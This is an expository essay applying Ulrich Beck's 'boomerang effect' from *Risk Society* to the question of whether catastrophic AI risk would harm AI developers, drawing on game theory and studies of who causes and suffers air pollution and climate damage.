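# The boomerang effect and whether catastrophic AI risk spares its producers

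## Beck's risk society and the question it raises about AI

The boomerang effect is the claim that the dangers modern industry creates sooner or later also strike the people who produce them or profit from them. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) made this claim in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), which Mark Ritter translated into English as *Risk Society* (1992). Beck was thinking mainly of radioactivity and of poisons in air, water and food. His idea also bears on artificial intelligence, which a small number of companies are developing in competition with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that some specialists find it plausible that AI could cause human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible.

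This raises the questions of whether an AI catastrophe would reach the people who build AI and, if it would in at least some cases, why they keep racing, that is, developing at full speed against their rivals. A hazard that threatens its makers seems as though it should correct itself, since they have a selfish motive to prevent it. If such hazards did correct themselves, governments could worry less about AI than about dangers that don't reach the people who cause them.

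### Beck and his book

Beck's family fled Pomerania ahead of the advancing Soviet forces and resettled in Hanover, according to the obituary *The Author of Risk Society* (Social Science Space, 2015). He studied law for a term at Freiburg, then sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science at Munich (LMU Munich, *Personal Data*). He was a professor at Bamberg when *Risk Society* appeared. He later taught in Munich and London, and in 2011 he sat on the ethics commission that the German government set up to evaluate nuclear energy.

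The book came out in the same year as the Chernobyl accident, which spread fallout across Europe and illustrated Beck's argument. Walker (1996), in *Only safe in a lover's arms*, put its sales at about 60,000 copies, a very large number for academic sociology, and it has since been translated into more than 25 languages. *Ulrich Beck, a European Sociologist with a Cosmopolitan Intent* (2015), a tribute in the International Sociological Association's magazine *Global Dialogue*, likens the book's reception in Germany to an earthquake.

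Beck laid out the main idea in the opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*. Industrial societies had long argued over how to distribute income, schooling and property, and how to justify the unequal shares. Higher productivity and the welfare state then made real hunger rare in the rich countries of the West, so economic growth lost part of its justification. Growth also created hazards on an unprecedented scale, and people began to argue about how those were distributed as well. In a risk society, this argument over manufactured dangers joins the argument over wealth and partly overrides it. Beck dated the start of the change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, but he considered the country still in transition, writing, "We do not yet live in a risk society."

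Beck recognized that danger is as old as humanity, but he distinguished the personal risks Columbus took from nuclear fission and radioactive waste, which endanger people who never chose the risk. He also thought that hazards had changed in kind. Nineteenth-century Londoners could smell the polluted Thames, but nobody can smell radiation or a trace of pesticide in milk. The public learns of such dangers only through instruments, theories and experts, so whoever defines a danger gains power over how people respond to it. Manufactured dangers also spread beyond the place that made them, and some outlast the generation that made them. Beck noted that private insurers would not cover nuclear plants.

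AI fits parts of this description well. Here too, experts have to infer the worst dangers, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release. But Beck wrote about harms that had already begun to accumulate, and the AI catastrophes in dispute have not happened, so evidence from pollution should be applied to them with care.

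Not everyone accepted that Beck had found something new. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, quoted in Social Science Space, asked whether weather forecasting plays a fundamentally different role in society from praying to weather gods. Beck wanted the book to show a future that was only beginning to take shape, and he did not present it as empirical research. His boomerang effect was therefore a thesis with illustrations, and it needs testing case by case.

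Smog is the most familiar of those examples. Factories in an industrial district foul the air until the authorities declare an alert. Production then stops, even at the plants that caused the smog. Beck observed that smog affects everyone regardless of how much each person produced. The polluter therefore suffers, but no more than a neighbour who polluted nothing.

### Who the producers are and what counts as a catastrophe

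Beck used "producer" to mean whoever creates a hazard, and he usually mentioned those who profit from it as well. For AI, the producers are the companies that build the most capable systems and the people who make decisions for those companies. From here on, "developer" means the same thing, which is narrower than the definition in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, where it covers any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI system. The company and the people sometimes need separating, because both can go bankrupt but only the people can die in a pandemic.

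Few firms produce leading AI systems because building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of Bengio and colleagues. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it classes a developer as "large" if its yearly revenue exceeds 500 million dollars. Wharton names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the firms the law covers, and at the end of 2026 these three are still the obvious examples of producers. The leading language systems that Bengio and colleagues list also include several Chinese ones, among them DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so no single government oversees all the producers.

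Official and scholarly definitions of "catastrophe" differ widely. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the harm must come from a single incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm. Counted in lives, this bar is tens of thousands of times higher than California's.

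The choice between these definitions matters for Beck's question. An incident that kills sixty people will very probably kill nobody who runs an AI company, though it may damage the company's finances. A disaster that kills millions might kill some of the people who run these companies, depending on where it strikes and how it spreads. Extinction would certainly kill them all. The millions-of-deaths definition is more useful here because it picks out events that seriously threaten producers' own lives. The Californian threshold remains important for lawsuits and fines.

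Researchers also disagree about whether "catastrophic" covers the worst outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word only for disasters from which humanity could eventually recover and calls unrecoverable ones "existential". *Dimensional Characterization* treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. The wider usage suits the boomerang question better because the producer most clearly shares the victims' fate if humanity goes extinct, so "catastrophe" here includes extinction.

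Even an existential catastrophe would not necessarily kill the people who caused it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive, and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future for good but may stay alive and even prosper. A producer worried only about dying would have little reason to fear prosperous disempowerment.

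Beck used "risk" for almost any manufactured danger. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a hazard, an event or activity that could cause harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A person's exposure here means the probability and size of the harm that person would suffer if the hazard came about. Two people can face the same hazard with very different exposure, for instance if one of them owns a well-stocked house on a remote island.

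### Expected value, externalities and equilibrium

Three ideas from economics and game theory (the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices) explain why producers may keep creating a hazard that also harms them. Beck's example of smog illustrates all three. The figures below are invented.

Five factories stand in a valley. Each owner can burn clean fuel or a dirty fuel that saves 100,000 euros a winter. Each plant that burns the dirty fuel raises the chance of a smog alert by ten percentage points. An alert shuts all five plants and costs each owner 400,000 euros.

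The **expected value** of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the other four owners burn clean fuel and the fifth is considering dirty fuel. She would save 100,000 euros for certain and lose 400,000 with a probability of 10 per cent, an expected loss of 40,000. The expected value of switching is therefore a gain of 60,000 euros. The boomerang effect would reach her about one winter in ten, but the expected loss is too small to change her mind. With everything else unchanged, a shutdown would have to cost her more than a million euros for switching to have a negative expected value.

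An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person deciding, who therefore has no selfish reason to count it. Her switch imposes an expected loss of 40,000 euros on each of the other four owners, 160,000 in all. Including her own 40,000, the valley's expected loss is 200,000 euros, while she saves 100,000. That total doesn't include any harm to the residents' lungs. The danger she creates is both external and shared, since she bears one fifth of the business loss and the other owners bear the rest. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues say that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential harm from the risks their systems create.

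A **Nash equilibrium**, named after the American mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The table gives one owner's expected result for a winter, in thousands of euros.

| | The other four burn clean fuel | The other four burn dirty fuel |
|---|---|---|
| She burns clean fuel | 0 | −160 |
| She burns dirty fuel | +60 | −100 |

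Each owner is 60,000 euros better off burning the dirty fuel, whatever the others do. So all five burn it, the chance of an alert rises to 50 per cent, and each expects to lose 100,000 euros. If they had all stayed with clean fuel, none would have lost anything. But an owner who switches back alone expects to lose 160,000 euros. All five polluting is therefore the Nash equilibrium, even though it is bad for each of them by their own accounting. This can happen without any owner being stupid or unusually greedy.

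The result depends on the numbers. If an alert cost each owner 1.2 million euros, the dirty fuel would save her 100,000 and cost her 120,000 in expectation, so she would avoid it without any law or agreement. A large enough boomerang effect does deter the producer. A large part of the dispute about racing is whether AI resembles the first valley or the second. This is hard to settle because experts differ widely on how likely the disaster is, and it is unclear how to weigh one's own death against money. The valley's owners also get another winter in which to learn and renegotiate, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no learning from the failure after an existential catastrophe.

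### Prudential and moral reasons

The factory owner has both a prudential and a moral reason to burn clean fuel. The prudential reason concerns her own good, since an alert would shut her plant. The moral reason is that she owes it to her neighbours not to pollute their air or cause their plants to close, and it would be just as strong if the wind always blew the smoke away from her. Where the boomerang effect holds, it gives producers a prudential reason, which is why it appeals to people who doubt that conscience will restrain an industry.

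A developer might also have strong self-interested reasons to slow down but fail to act on them, because it doesn't see them or because it gives them little weight.

How much a producer's own exposure adds to the motive to prevent a catastrophe depends on what the producer already cares about. It would add next to nothing for someone who valued every human life equally, since her own death would be one more among some eight billion, but for someone perfectly selfish it would be the only consideration. Most people who run companies presumably care much more about themselves and their families than about strangers, but still care somewhat about strangers, so the prospect of sharing the disaster could affect what they do.

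## What the boomerang effect claims

People who cause a disaster that will also harm them have a selfish reason to prevent it only if they can foresee that harm while they still have time to act. Beck described several ways hazards return to their source, and these differ a good deal in how foreseeable the harm is and how much time there is to act.

### From unequal danger to shared smog

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck begins with a rule that seems to count against his argument: wealth gathers at the top and risks at the bottom. Unskilled workers lose their jobs more often than skilled ones. Some occupations involve far more radiation, stress and toxic chemicals than others, and low-income families live in the cheap districts near factories. People also put up with more danger when their income is at stake.

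Money and education then widen the gap. A family with savings can move away, buy a second home or pay extra for eggs from well-kept hens. A shopper who follows the news knows to avoid liver from old steers, which can contain a lot of lead. Beck granted that such choices probably strengthen the old inequalities.

He argued, however, that these private escape routes shrink as the hazards grow. A careful household can change its diet, but it draws its water from the same pipe as everyone else. Forests were dying in rural areas far from any industry, and rich and poor breathe the same air. Meanwhile, governments and companies promote private escape all the more eagerly. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, published in a German trade-union monthly ten months after Chernobyl, Beck (1987) complained that ministries had responded to the supposedly near-impossible accident by appealing to each citizen's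 "personal responsibility".

Beck summarized the argument as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He immediately added that hazards have this levelling effect only within their scope and among the people they affect. This leaves open how wide a hazard's scope is. Smog over an industrial valley, for example, levels the differences between the valley's residents but does not affect a shareholder who lives three hundred kilometres away.

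Beck distinguished the boomerang effect, in which a hazard harms the people who produced it, from the mere spread of hazards. Acid air from industrial regions had damaged lakes in Canada and forests in northern Scandinavia, and food chains connect almost everyone on Earth. But pollutants can cross borders in these ways without harming the people who released them.

### The forms of return

The most obvious form is harm to the producer's own life or health, which can be called **direct return**. Beck's international example is pesticides. Rich countries moved hazardous industries to poor ones and sold them farm chemicals, and the residues returned to the rich countries in fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves. The harm there is probably much lighter than in the poor countries. Beck cited a report of 120 deaths from pesticides on Trinidad, an island of 1.2 million people, but gave no corresponding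 figure for European tea drinkers.

A hazard can also damage the basis of the producer's own business. Here Beck relied on West German agriculture. Between 1951 and 1983 the use of artificial fertiliser rose from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare, or about 2.6 times. Farmers used 25,000 tonnes of other agricultural chemicals in 1975 and 35,000 in 1983. Grain yields doubled, but potato yields rose by only 20 per cent. Meanwhile the soil lost fertility, the danger of erosion grew, and plants and animals that farming depends on disappeared. Beck quoted a report by the German government's environmental advisers, according to which 519 of 680 plant species were endangered. (The English edition places these plants in Greenland, probably a mistranslation of *Grünland*, the German for grassland.)

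These figures show that each extra kilogram of fertiliser produced less additional food, but not that the farmers were worse off. A farmer who doubles his grain yield may well earn more, and extra fertiliser brings diminishing returns even on healthy soil. The lost fertility and the erosion are better evidence for a boomerang, but Beck gave no numbers for them.

The example also makes it hard to say who the producer is. The fertiliser damages the farmer's soil, but the company that sold it to him doesn't own the field. Beck saw farmers as squeezed by European agricultural policy and dependent on the chemical industry, and he thought that in such a system everyone is partly a cause and nobody takes responsibility. The harm could therefore come back to the weakest producers and miss those who profit most.

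Beck called another form of return "ecological expropriation". Land prices fall where a company builds a nuclear or coal-fired power station, or even plans one. A dying forest loses its market value, and a toxic spill can make farmland useless. The owners keep their legal title but lose most of its value. Buyers stay away whether the land is contaminated or people only think it is. Beck observed that after Chernobyl, a lettuce could be as green and crisp as ever and still be worthless to its owner.

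He extended the idea to money, market share and legitimacy, meaning roughly the public's acceptance of an industry and its authority. When the public blames an industry, its sales fall, it spends heavily on advertising to win back trust, and officials start checking decisions that managers used to make alone. **Indirect return** here means any harm that comes back as lost money, property, legal freedom or public trust, such as the farmer's ruined soil or a successful lawsuit against an AI company.

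Many of Beck's cases of expropriation are weak examples of a boomerang, though, because the losers didn't create the hazard. The family whose house loses value beside the power station didn't build the station, and the fishermen didn't poison the sea. Beck acknowledged that the effect impairs everyone, not only the source of the hazard, but the power company may lose nothing when its neighbours do. He also expected hazards to divide business into winners and losers, and he named the makers of Geiger counters, dried milk and frozen food as winners from the Chernobyl fallout.

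### Nuclear war and the missing warning

Beck claimed that perpetrator and victim sooner or later become the same. His extreme case was a nuclear world war, which would also destroy the side that started it. But he noted that this boomerang effect would exist only after the war, when nobody would be left for it to affect. Drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, he concluded that the threat leaves no tangible trace in the present.

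Ecological damage undermines farming while the farmers are still at work, and it shows up in "the pocketbooks of the wealthy and the health of the powerful". Beck reported that officials of different parties had begun to sound apocalyptic about it.

Pollution can therefore change a producer's behaviour through feedback, because the producer notices some damage while there is still enough time and money to act differently. A final catastrophe, by contrast, does all its damage at once and leaves nobody to learn from it.

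Suppose the owner of a dirty factory loses one per cent of her property to pollution every year, while the owner of an explosive factory has a one per cent chance each year of losing everything in an explosion. Their expected losses in the first year are the same. The first owner sees her loss in the accounts every year, but the second has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of going fifty years without any loss. Even then, her clean record would be weak evidence about the size of the risk, because she would have about a 95 per cent chance of the same record if the yearly chance of an explosion were only 0.1 per cent.

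Beck emphasized that people can act on a danger before it strikes. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe and argued that expecting a disaster creates pressure to act, however safe the world may be by objective measures. Many young people had already protested against the nuclear threat by the time he wrote his book. A farmer can notice a failed harvest without a theory, although he may need one to explain it. But someone warning of a future harm has to persuade others with theories and estimates, which an industry that profits from the hazard can dispute.

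Even a real accident may not settle such a dispute. Beck remarked that the engineers' probability calculations would remain true if three or four more nuclear plants blew up, since improbable events do happen. He overstated this, because a very low estimate would be hard to defend after four more explosions. But the engineers could still plausibly call a single accident bad luck.

With AI too, developers could get the feedback that Beck saw in pollution only from accidents short of extinction. Those accidents would need to have the same causes as a larger catastrophe, and developers would have to recognize them as warnings.

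### What Beck did not claim

Beck's boomerang effect is compatible with unequal danger. In 1987 he wrote that the old rule of wealth at the top and risks at the bottom still applied in many areas. He thought it had ceased to apply to nuclear and chemical hazards only "in a certain sense", namely that the rich and powerful were not safe from them either. They could still be much safer than other people. In *Risk and the New Modernity*, a review of the English edition, Carter (1993) objected that exposure was still far from equal.

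Beck himself later put more weight on the inequality. In *World at Risk*, a paper based on a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, he described a "radical asymmetry" between the people who take risks and profit from them and the people who suffer the consequences without having had a say. He added that decision-makers often export danger to poor countries or to future generations.

The original thesis is harder to defend when the danger falls on people not yet born. Beck gave no time limit beyond "sooner or later", and some of his own examples are very slow. The German environmental advisers feared that nitrate from fertiliser might take years or decades to reach deep groundwater. A chemical executive who approves a product at sixty may well die before anyone drinks the contaminated water. The harm might still return to his company or his country, but this wouldn't give him a selfish reason to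 hold back unless he cared about what happened to them after his death. The lack of a time limit also makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a producer who has come to no harm will be harmed later.

Beck was least certain whether a shared danger would move people to act. He thought people who see no escape from a danger eventually stop wanting to think about it, and he expected society to swing between hysteria and indifference. In 1987 he traced both moods to the same cause, a danger that people cannot imagine but still have to live with. By 2006 he had reduced the possible reactions to denial, apathy and transformation. He hoped for transformation, but his 1986 chapter had ended by asking whether everyone can act together politically, whether anxiety is too shaky a foundation for a movement, and whether frightened people might look for scapegoats instead.

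In his smog example, Beck noted that spa towns had so far opposed setting standards, even though smog is terrible for health resorts.

People may also keep quiet because they depend on the industry that endangers them. In their introduction to Beck's *Risk Society* (1992), the sociologists Scott Lash and Brian Wynne discuss fieldwork with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on their hills. Despite what scientists told them, many farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. They were reluctant to say so because quite a few had children, siblings or friends who worked there, and people often split their own week between the farm and the plant. Their position was close to that of Beck's producers, since they shared in both the danger and the income from the plant, but the danger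 did not make them open opponents.

### Similar ideas

Several other ideas resemble the boomerang effect closely enough to cause confusion.

**Universal exposure** means that a hazard reaches everybody, including its creators if people made it, so universal exposure to a manufactured hazard implies a boomerang effect. A boomerang effect doesn't imply universal exposure, since erosion can ruin only the farmer who caused it. Exposure can also be universal but unequal. As Carter pointed out, everyone receives some radioactivity from human sources, but particular places and groups receive more than others.

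Beck's clearest example of an **externality**, harm that doesn't come back to its producer, is the forests of Norway and Sweden. These countries had hardly any heavily polluting industry, but other countries' emissions were killing their trees, and a factory owner abroad could lose nothing as a result.

**Blowback** is a term from intelligence work for the unintended consequences of a covert operation that later hurt the country responsible. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, partly because they feared that the United States was planning another coup. This kind of blowback happens because people decide to retaliate, whereas smog reaches the polluter even if nobody wishes him harm. A government can sometimes prevent retaliation by deterring or appeasing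 an opponent, but neither method works on smog. Beck similarly distinguished ecological and financial dangers, which are side effects, from terrorism, in which someone intends the catastrophe.

**Skin in the game** is a personal stake in the outcome of one's own decisions. People often take on such a stake to win trust. Beck mocked ministers who jump into rivers or have their children eat hamburgers to prove everything is safe. In 1990 the British agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras during the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease. One burger was a tiny stake compared with the national beef supply he was defending. A boomerang effect doesn't depend on anyone volunteering. Where no natural boomerang exists, a law could create skin in the game, for instance by requiring the managers of a chemical plant to live beside it.

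The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) distinguished risk from danger. For him, a risk is the possibility that a decision will have harmful consequences that people can attribute to whoever made it. A danger is a possible loss that people attribute to something outside themselves, such as the weather or another person's decision. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* applies this distinction to the Japanese nuclear accident of 2011. The people who decide to run a reactor see a possible accident as a risk, while residents who have no part in the decision see it as a danger arising from other people's mistakes. This difference brings the two groups into conflict.

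Beck, in 2008, used the words differently, with "danger" for what came from nature and "risk" for what came from human decisions, so a reactor accident was a risk for the residents as well. He also came to regret how he had handled the term "risk". In an interview with Sørensen in *Risikosamfundet*, fifteen years after the book appeared, he said he had written it without drawing on the specialist literature. He had since learned that specialists used "risk" for uncertainty that can in principle be calculated, which he had not wanted to describe.

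Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger still applies when the boomerang effect occurs. If a reactor's manager lives in the same town as the residents and fallout reaches them all, they may suffer identical harm, but the manager earned a salary from the reactor and could have argued for shutting it down. In Luhmann's terms, AI developers run a risk and the rest of humanity faces a danger, even if the same catastrophe would kill them all.

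## Whether pollution and climate damage reach those who cause them

Beck used smog as his model of a hazard that spares nobody, but he had no measurements of who breathed it or how much each person had caused. Researchers now estimate both exposure and responsibility for air pollution and climate change, and they have found no group that escapes entirely. How much of the damage returns to the polluters is harder to settle. For climate change, the answer depends on whether losses are measured in money or as a percentage of income.

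### Who causes air pollution and who breathes it

Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities*, tested something close to Beck's smog example in the United States. They studied PM2.5, airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which they describe as the country's largest environmental health risk. These particles harm the people who breathe them, so the study concerns direct return.

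The researchers assigned pollution to buyers rather than to factories, according to Public Health Post's *Pollute Less, Suffer More*. They traced the particles to an end use, such as food, and then to the people who consume it, grouped by race and ethnicity. They could then compare the exposure each group's consumption causes with the exposure the group suffers.

Non-Hispanic white Americans breathe about 17 per cent less pollution than their consumption causes. Black Americans breathe 56 per cent more than theirs causes, and Hispanic Americans 63 per cent more. About half of the disparity comes from differences in how much people consume, and half from differences in how dirty their air is. The kinds of goods each group buys matter less.

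The 83 per cent figure for white Americans compares the total pollution they breathe with the total they cause, so it does not show that 83 per cent of their own pollution comes back to them. If two towns of equal size each sent all their smoke to the other, each would breathe exactly as much as it caused, but nobody would breathe their own smoke. Even where the smoke stays in the town that produces it, a single household that buys less makes the air cleaner by too little to notice. A perfect balance between groups would therefore give an individual consumer almost no selfish reason to change.

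The difference in the air people breathe is smaller than these percentages might suggest. *A hyperlocal hybrid data fusion near-road PM2.5 and NO2 annual risk*, a 2023 study, estimates that non-white Americans breathe 11 per cent more PM2.5 than white Americans, and 39 per cent more nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from vehicle engines and collects near busy roads. Beck could fairly cite the 11 per cent in his support, since incomes differ by far more.

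Exposure to PM2.5 fell by about half between 2002 and 2015 for all three groups that Tessum and colleagues studied, but the mismatch between the pollution each group caused and the pollution it breathed remained high. *Satellite data for environmental justice*, a 2024 review, found the same pattern across several American studies: absolute gaps generally shrank as pollution fell, while relative gaps shrank less or grew. If one district's pollution falls from 20 units to 10 and another's from 15 to 7.5, the absolute gap halves, but the first district still has a third more pollution than the second.

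The exact percentages may depend on study design. *Methodological Design Choices Can Affect Air Pollution Exposure Disparity Estimates* (2026) used particle pollution from Californian farming to show that the choice of study area and comparison group can change both the size of the gaps and which group is worse off. A more serious limitation for Beck's thesis is that Tessum and colleagues counted consumers rather than owners. A refinery's owners profit from it and decide how it runs, but the study did not examine where they live, which affects their exposure.

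### Who loses from a warmer climate

Carbon dioxide should suit Beck's argument better than smog does, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere and nobody can move upwind of it. In March 2026, Marshall Burke of Stanford and his colleagues published estimates in *Nature* of the economic damage that particular emitters have caused. They measured how hot years affect economic output, including in later years, and linked the losses to each emitter's carbon dioxide.

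According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), American emissions since 1990 have caused more than 10 trillion dollars of damage worldwide, of which nearly 3 trillion fell on the United States itself. BBC Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* gives the totals for 1990 to 2020, in trillions of dollars:

| | Damage caused to the world | Damage suffered from all emitters |
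|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| European Union | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The United States caused more climate damage than any other country and also suffered the most. Burke explained that its share of the world economy is larger than its share of emissions. So climate change does cause a rich emitter large monetary losses.

About $13 trillion of America's $16 trillion in climate losses came from other countries' emissions, so America could not have prevented that part by cutting its own. Americans bear only about 30 cents of every dollar of damage that American emissions cause. A US government that cared only about Americans would therefore count less than a third of the damage its country's emissions cause.

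Almost none of the climate damage an individual causes comes back to them. Burke and colleagues estimate that one extra long-haul flight a year adds about $25,000 of damage between 2021 and 2100. Split evenly among eight billion people, that damage costs the passenger about 0.0003 cents. Even a thousand times that share would be too small to notice.

The delay between emissions and damage further weakens the boomerang effect. The same flights cause only about 165 dollars of damage up to 2020. Stanford reports that the emissions linked to the oil company Saudi Aramco between 1988 and 2015 had caused 3 trillion dollars of damage by 2020, and could cause 64 trillion by the end of the century, when most of the people who approved those oil sales will be dead.

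These sums are rough. Burke's team's estimate for Aramco was nearly five times as high when it included the lasting effects of heat on growth. The researchers also left out losses that don't appear in economic output, such as extinctions, so they consider their totals conservative.

Measuring losses in money also understates hardship in poor regions, where the losses are a much larger share of national output. In *Climate Inequality Report 2025*, Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2025) estimate that the richest tenth of humanity causes about 47 per cent of emissions through its consumption and bears about 3 per cent of "relative income losses", while the poorest half causes 10 per cent and bears about 74 per cent. These losses are projections, which the report dates to 2050 in its text but to 2025 in the note to its chart.

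A relative loss here is the percentage by which climate change lowers a person's income, so the 3 per cent is not a share of the money lost. On average, someone in the richest tenth emits more than twenty times as much as someone in the poorest half and loses roughly a fifth as large a percentage of income. The richer person can still lose more money. Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *Global Income Inequality by 2050*, the source of the loss figures, calculate that someone in the richest 1 per cent earns about 89 times as much after tax as someone in the poorest half. If that person's percentage loss were also a fifth as large, they would lose about eighteen times as much money.

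The two studies are therefore compatible. Percentages are the better guide to suffering, because losing a tenth of a very low income can mean going hungry, but dollars are the better guide to the motives of a selfish polluter, who weighs a profit against a climate loss. Only the small part of the loss that comes from their own emissions matters to that polluter.

Chancel and colleagues also count emissions by who owns the polluting firms, which comes closer to Beck's idea of a producer. The richest 1 per cent account for 15 per cent of emissions when counted by consumption, but for 41 per cent of the emissions from privately owned capital. The second figure excludes household heating, private cars and government activity, which produce about 42 per cent of the world's emissions. Shareholders profit from the pollution and have some say over it, so they resemble Beck's producers more than airline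 passengers do. They are also among the people with the most money to spend on protection.

### Whether wealth buys distance

Several sociologists had already objected that Beck underestimated how well money protects people from risk. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argued that risk reinforces the existing distribution of wealth. He wrote that Beck's boomerang "rarely returns to the pitcher", and that affluent people, unlike the poor, can still buy their way out of danger. He also took up the sociologist Alan Scott's argument that smog is as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places have less of it than others.

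Mythen's examples vary in strength. He described how poor residents of New Orleans, most of them African American, had no transport to leave the city when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. This is good evidence that wealth helps people escape, but the rich residents who drove away hadn't produced the hurricane. The accidents at Chernobyl and at Bhopal, the Indian city where a pesticide plant leaked poisonous gas in 1984, are closer to Beck's subject. The worst harm fell on plant workers and people living nearby. The workers belonged to the organisations that produced the hazards, so the harm did reach those organisations, but mostly the people in them who had little power.

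Mythen also quoted an observation that seems to support Beck. Western states developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons during the Cold War, and their soldiers later faced enemies suspected of having such weapons. The danger again returned to the countries that had produced it, but it fell on soldiers who had neither invented the weapons nor profited from selling them.

The evidence on air pollution supports Mythen less well. White Americans consume more than their share but breathe air that is only moderately cleaner, so his "rarely" is too strong for a whole group. He also criticised Beck for relying on a narrow set of dramatic cases, though he relied largely on examples himself. He conceded in a note that Beck had allowed for risks to add to class differences during the transition to a risk society.

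Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, went further than Mythen, arguing that manufactured hazards make class more important than before. Curran thought Beck had reached the opposite conclusion because he treated risks as catastrophes without distinguishing degrees of damage. When damage comes in degrees, it is worth paying to be a little less exposed. The better-off can therefore reduce their exposure, leaving everyone else to face the hazards that remain. This is the basis of what Curran calls "risk-class".

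In a hypothetical city with mild smog, a house on the breezy hills costs about the same as one in the valley, and families of all incomes live in both. As the smog thickens, richer families outbid poorer ones for the hills. The air gets worse across the whole city, but some hill residents now breathe cleaner air than the city average. The smog reaches everyone, but how much a family breathes now depends on its income.

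Research on American air pollution only partly supports this, because income alone doesn't explain who is exposed. The 2024 satellite review found that racial gaps were typically larger and more consistent than income gaps. *Industrial Pollution and Health in Louisiana*, a 2026 review, reports that Black and Hispanic Americans breathe more PM2.5 than white Americans even after researchers account for income. It links some of the pattern to redlining, the practice of marking certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as unsafe for mortgage lending. Residents of those neighbourhoods still breathe dirtier air.

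The climate evidence fits Curran better. *Climate shocks and the distribution of income and wealth* (2026) starts from the point that wealthier households can better insure themselves against a loss of income. Bothe and colleagues estimate that climate change could cancel the entire increase in the poorest half's share of world income since 1980. The effect on wealth inequality is unclear, partly because rich people own most of the coastal property, factories and shares that a changing climate can damage. In *Climate change and the global distribution of wealth* (2025), Chancel, Mohren and colleagues describe a potentially substantial effect whose direction is uncertain.

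In *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South* (2026), Özgür shifts the argument from individual households to relations between countries. She accepts that hazards cross borders, but argues that countries and communities have very unequal means to protect themselves, hold someone accountable and repair the damage. In her view, these inequalities keep exposure unequal however interconnected the world becomes. She uses "global South" to mean a position that colonial and later history created within unequal power relations, rather than a fixed region.

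Özgür calls this arrangement an "unequal risk regime". The pursuit of profit creates hazards, and companies or governments move them somewhere else. The harm then builds up too slowly to attract much attention, and the institutions that decide what counts as evidence help to hide it. Beck's own pesticide example shows how this could work. Residues in tea came back to the countries that had exported the chemicals, but people there were best able to deal with them, because laboratories could detect the residues and officials could set limits. Farm workers abroad handled the chemicals directly, often without such testing or limits. Özgür wants to transform Beck's theory rather than abandon it.

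### Beck's replies

Beck had conceded much of this before Curran's article appeared. In *Climate for Change, or How to Create a Green Modernity?* (2010), he called social inequality and climate change two sides of the same coin. He wrote that climate change threatened to push the poorest people of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, over the edge, though they were the least responsible for it. He also used Katrina as an image, as Mythen had.

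He called this only half the truth. He argued that climate change also dissolves the inequalities it worsens, because the greater the threat to the planet, the less even the wealthiest and most powerful can avoid it. He therefore described climate change as "both hierarchical and democratic". He thought this could push countries to cooperate, since none could deal with the threat alone.

Nobody can yet use climate data to test Beck's claim about greater threats, because the world has not experienced the warming he had in mind. American air pollution offers weak evidence for it. Some studies found that relative gaps in exposure grew as the air became cleaner, as one would expect if heavier pollution affects people more equally. But the gaps may instead have grown because regulators cleaned up white neighbourhoods first.

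More importantly for the boomerang effect, Beck also conceded in the essay that climate policy needs a majority of people who will vote for it, often against their own personal interest. He said this after asking why environmental destruction had provoked nothing like the storming of the Bastille. If the returning damage already gave voters a strong enough selfish reason, they wouldn't have to vote against their interest, so Beck evidently didn't expect exposure alone to persuade them.

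In a 2013 reply, Beck objected that Curran had looked only at the risks individuals face. He said Curran had neglected systemic risks, which involve the state, science, companies, the law and the mass media, and had not considered how the two kinds of risk depend on each other. Beck also thought class was too weak a concept to describe the explosive inequalities of a world risk society.

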